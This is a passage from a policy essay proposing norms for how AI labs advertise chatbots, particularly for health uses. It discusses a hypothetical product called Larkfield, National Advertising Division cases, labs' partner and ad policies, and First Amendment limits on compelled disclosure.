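The bigger drawback is bad publicity. If one health question in 200 concerns an emergency, 15,000 people a day ask Larkfield about one. A newspaper could fairly report that 4% of them, or 600 people a day, may be putting off urgent care after talking to Larkfield. Some of them would have waited anyway, so Larkfield would want to publish a comparison. If 7 in 100 volunteers decided to wait after using a search engine, Larkfield's 4% would become a selling point. The last sentence is easy to write, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it.

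Now suppose that Larkfield launches its new model with this line:

> Meet Larkfield 5. Doctor-level answers, whenever your family needs them.

A cautious marketing department might change it to "Larkfield 5 scored 91% on a written exam for doctors." That is true, and the company has the score, but many readers would still conclude that the answers are as good as a doctor's. A copy test would probably show this, so the first norm calls for a bigger change:

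> Larkfield 5 can turn your notes about a symptom into a list of questions for your doctor.

Larkfield can support this claim with a modest in-house test. But it has given up "doctor-level", the phrase people would have remembered, and stopped advertising help in the middle of the night, which is what frightened parents want most. The new model may also look no better than the old one. Larkfield can still publish the exam score in its technical report.

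Small changes in wording can determine whether reviewers accept a safety claim. SafelyYou sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes. According to *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, the company gave the National Advertising Division data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities. In August 2026 the division still rejected the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls", because SafelyYou had warned in its own report against drawing conclusions about cause. But it accepted the claim that the system reduces falls by 40% "in the senior living communities we serve".

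That result is slightly odd because "reduces" is also a claim about cause, and the added phrase only limits where it applies. Families choosing a care home might hear the same promise in both versions. Under the first norm, SafelyYou would have to find out whether they do, or write that falls were 40% lower in the homes that used the system.

### Rules that labs already impose on others

OpenAI already has strict rules on implied claims, but they apply to the companies that now advertise in ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026) prohibits "unfounded claims about capabilities, pricing, outcomes" and exaggerated results. It also bans unsupported treatment claims and limits health ads to approved advertisers. Automated systems do most of the reviewing, and people handle the harder cases. They check an ad's words, its images and the page it links to, which is close to judging its net impression. Companies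 that break the rules can lose their accounts.

OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) makes advertisers responsible for substantiating claims about performance, risks and expected results, even if OpenAI's own software wrote the advertisement.

OpenAI also restricts what people say about products they build on its models. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, they may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials". In *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association asks Congress to impose a similar restriction by banning chatbots that present themselves as licensed clinicians.

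Anthropic has comparable rules for its business partners. Its *Claude Partner Network Agreement* forbids them to make false or misleading statements about the programme and requires them to get Anthropic's consent before issuing a press release about taking part. Anthropic's business terms, in a copy from the reseller Carahsoft, require customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

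These rules don't cover what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own products, and neither company seems to have published an equivalent for its own marketing. Their lawyers presumably review advertisements, but outsiders can't see what standard they apply. OpenAI could make a good start by applying its advertising policies to its own launch posts and reports. A rival would probably need OpenAI's approval to run an advertisement in ChatGPT with a story like Ayrin Santoso's, in which a chatbot recognised a possible stroke.

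Labs have promised more about documentation than about marketing. In 2023 the leading American developers promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities, safety tests and effects on society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to publish each model's capabilities, limits, prohibited uses and a summary of its test results. It gives that developer 64% for transparency about results.

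OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta has refused to sign it. The code covers documentation but not advertising. A developer can list a model's weaknesses in its system card and leave them out of its commercials.

### Self-regulation and outside proposals

The National Advertising Division, run by the non-profit BBB National Programs, is the one body that regularly examines how AI companies advertise and publishes what it finds. The *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 143 case outcomes, including 106 from competitors' challenges and 34 from the division's own monitoring. When choosing what to monitor, the division looks for advertising that targets vulnerable people, exploits fear or confusion, or makes claims that consumers can't evaluate themselves. Publicity about chatbots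 and health could meet all three criteria.

The division's AI cases so far mostly concern narrower products. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* describes a decision about a baby monitor that supposedly detected laughing and crying. The division thought the evidence was insufficient, partly because the sample was small. Mon's *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (2026) reports the division's fourth AI inquiry in twelve months, into another fall-detection system.

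Companies usually cooperate with the National Advertising Division. Microsoft permanently dropped some of its productivity claims for Copilot during the division's inquiry, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). Of the division's 143 outcomes in 2025, 12 seem to have been referrals to the government, which it makes when a company won't take part or comply.

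Researchers have concentrated on technical reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One problem it describes is a report that scores a model "above human average" without explaining which humans. The standard lets developers have a third party vouch for details they can't safely publish.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, set conditions for papers that make safety claims about the most capable models. It argues that developers typically base such claims, for example "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation", on vague methods and internal testing, without giving independent researchers access. No lab appears to have formally adopted the proposed conditions,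 which do not cover advertising.

Proposals about health come closer to the second norm, though they remain recommendations. In a response to the FDA, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and its partners recommended that developers of chatbots used for mental health report performance evaluations, that there be a trusted outside evaluator, and that companies be required to designate the products they design for therapy. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) calls for safety standards, like crash tests for cars, for AI systems that give health advice, and describes claims that AI exceeds clinicians as premature.

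### The case against the norms

Stricter norms might lead labs to publish less. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that this meant 560,000 people, and that another 1.2 million were having conversations that suggested plans to harm themselves. The public needs this information, but a lab that has to attach an error rate to every sensitive figure may choose not to publish it.

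The second norm covers only promotional material, and those figures are clearly not promotional. OpenAI also showed that a company can publish usage and performance data together. It reported that its updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%, in automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Georgetown Law (2025) criticized the publication because OpenAI hadn't described its method in detail or promised regular updates, and had warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Still, doctors and parents learned far more from it than they would have from a bare count.

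Labs already choose what to disclose. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, has pointed out that companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. The second norm would make flattering counts harder to publish without affecting warnings, so what labs published would be less one-sided. Labs would still stop publishing some useful figures, since the norm doesn't require them to publish anything.

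A harder objection is that error rates can mislead, or that nobody can measure them for a product that answers any question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people ask a chatbot 10,000 health questions, 50 of them about emergencies, and it mishandles half of the emergencies and 0.5% of the rest. That makes about 75 mistakes, an error rate of 0.75%, so the company could truthfully advertise that over 99% of its answers were sound. This would reassure people asking about emergencies, even though the chatbot mishandles half of their questions.

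The company can measure the riskiest decision separately, as Larkfield did with emergencies, and report missed emergencies apart from false alarms. If it has no sound way to measure how often its product fails at a task, that is a reason not to advertise how many people use the product for that task. *Position* (2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governments now ask for. If that is right, it counts against making broad safety claims as much as against demanding error rates for them.

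Once a company has to publish a rate, its engineers will work to improve that number, perhaps by training on cases that resemble the test. Outside evaluators could partly address this by keeping the cases secret and changing them often, but the company would then have to give the evaluators access to each model before launch.

A lab that publishes its error rate ("4 in 100 decided they could wait") will look worse than a rival that writes "3 million people trust us", even if the rival's product is more dangerous. This is less of a problem for the first norm, because a rival that makes claims without evidence is breaking the law, and the lab can sue under the Lanham Act or complain to the National Advertising Division. But a rival that merely leaves out its error rate may be doing nothing illegal, so few labs will adopt the second norm unless others do so at the same time.

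AI labs that agree to limit their advertising may break antitrust law, because they are competitors. The FTC challenged California Dental Association rules that restricted how members advertised prices and quality. In 1999 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a court couldn't condemn the rules without a fuller inquiry, partly because they might protect patients from misleading claims. AI labs would be safest with a code that restricted only misleading claims.

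Critics can also object that people don't read warnings. Experiments suggest that blanket warnings do little to help people tell good answers from bad, so the objection would be serious if the norms produced more of them. But the first and third norms mostly remove claims, and the launch line for Larkfield 5 got no disclaimer. The second norm adds a few sentences, and if a copy test finds that readers miss them, the company should drop the statistic.

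The third norm has a flaw that the other three don't. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any output that interprets an individual's symptoms or test results for triage or diagnosis before it is given as advice to someone who might rely on it. OpenAI's rule on licensed advice covers only people who build or offer tools that advise others.

If each company ran an advert showing a mother asking its chatbot whether her feverish child needs a doctor, Anthropic would, on a literal reading, be promoting a use its policy restricts, and OpenAI would not. The third norm would then penalise the company with the more careful policy and reward any company that loosened its own. Labs could avoid this by agreeing on one list of restricted uses, much like the high-risk areas in Anthropic's policy, and letting an outside body maintain it. Without a shared list, the norm could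 do more harm than good.

### What the government could require

The First Amendment limits a government's power to impose these norms, though it doesn't stop a lab from adopting any of them itself. Requiring the second norm would raise the hardest First Amendment questions because it would force companies to publish something.

The main precedent in favour of such a law is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state can make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services, provided the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly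 burdensome.

The Court took a narrower view in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence. By five votes to four, the Court held that *Zauderer* didn't cover the first notice, because it concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The second notice failed because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the burden was too great. An unlicensed centre with a two-word billboard would have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

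A law based on the second norm would do better than California's on several points. It would concern the company's own product and apply only if the company chose to advertise a usage figure. Requiring a short sentence isn't much of a burden, though requiring a longer one could be. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up a fifth of every advertisement for sugary drinks.

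The state would also need evidence that a bare statistic misleads people, so it should run a copy test before it legislates. Without one, a court might call the harm hypothetical, as in *NIFLA*.

A developer would probably argue that an error rate isn't "uncontroversial", because experts disagree about which answers count as errors. In 2023 the same appeals court refused to let California require a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators didn't share the view behind the warning. Legislators could reduce the risk of a similar ruling by letting each company report its own results under a method it describes, although companies would then choose methods that make their results look good.

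*Zauderer* also applies only to commercial speech. If a court treated a usage report as a contribution to public debate, it would review any compelled disclosure in the report much more strictly. In 2024 the social network X won an appeal against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Legislators should therefore confine the disclosure duty to advertisements and launch posts.

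### Who would check

Labs could adopt the norms through a voluntary commitment, a self-regulatory code, or a legal safe harbour, which is a law that protects companies from some penalties if they follow approved rules.

| | Who checks compliance | What happens on a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The lab's own staff, plus journalists, researchers and any auditor the lab hires | Bad publicity, and possibly a deception case over the broken promise | The lab can reword or withdraw it at any time |
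| Self-regulatory code | An industry body, often after a rival complains | A published decision, then referral to a regulator or suspension from membership | Companies that never join |
| Legal safe harbour | A body that the regulator has approved and supervises | The company loses its protection and faces ordinary enforcement | It needs legislation, and other states or countries may ignore it |

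Voluntary commitments can have legal force. The FTC has long treated companies that break their published privacy policies as deceiving the public, and it could treat a broken promise about advertising the same way. European law is more explicit that a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, and this influences what they buy.

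The wording therefore has to be precise enough for others to tell when a lab has broken its promise. OpenAI's statement in its usage policies that "We publish what our systems can and can't do" is probably too vague to enforce. A regulator could easily check a promise never to advertise health usage without giving an error rate. Outside checks would make any promise more believable, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. Auditors with access for those assessments could also compare a lab's publicity with its internal results.

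Industry codes work best when companies want to remain members of the association behind them. In 2023 Britain's pharmaceutical trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years because the company had paid for weight-management courses for health professionals without making clear that they promoted its own drug. The fourth norm would forbid this kind of mixing of training and promotion. AI labs have no comparable advertising code, but they could ask the National Advertising Division (NAD) to run one. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, says of the two bodies' current roles, "The FTC enforces advertising laws, and the NAD enforces advertising norms."

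The United States already has a model for a safe harbour in its children's online privacy law. Industry groups write guidelines, the FTC approves them, and companies that follow them count as complying with the FTC's rule. The system depends on how well the groups supervise their members. In 2021 one group left the programme after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

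A lab can adopt the first and fourth norms on its own without losing much to its rivals. The second is better suited to a shared code, because no lab wants to be the only one that publishes its failures. Labs can't adopt the third until they have a common list of restricted uses.

A safe harbour would be the most attractive option for companies but the hardest to get. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. A safe harbour in one state wouldn't bind the others, and the attorneys general now suing OpenAI would probably fight any attempt by Congress to override them. Following the norms could still help a lab in a state court. In Florida, where civil penalties depend on what the company knew or should have known, a dated list of implied claims with the evidence for each would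 be a good defence.
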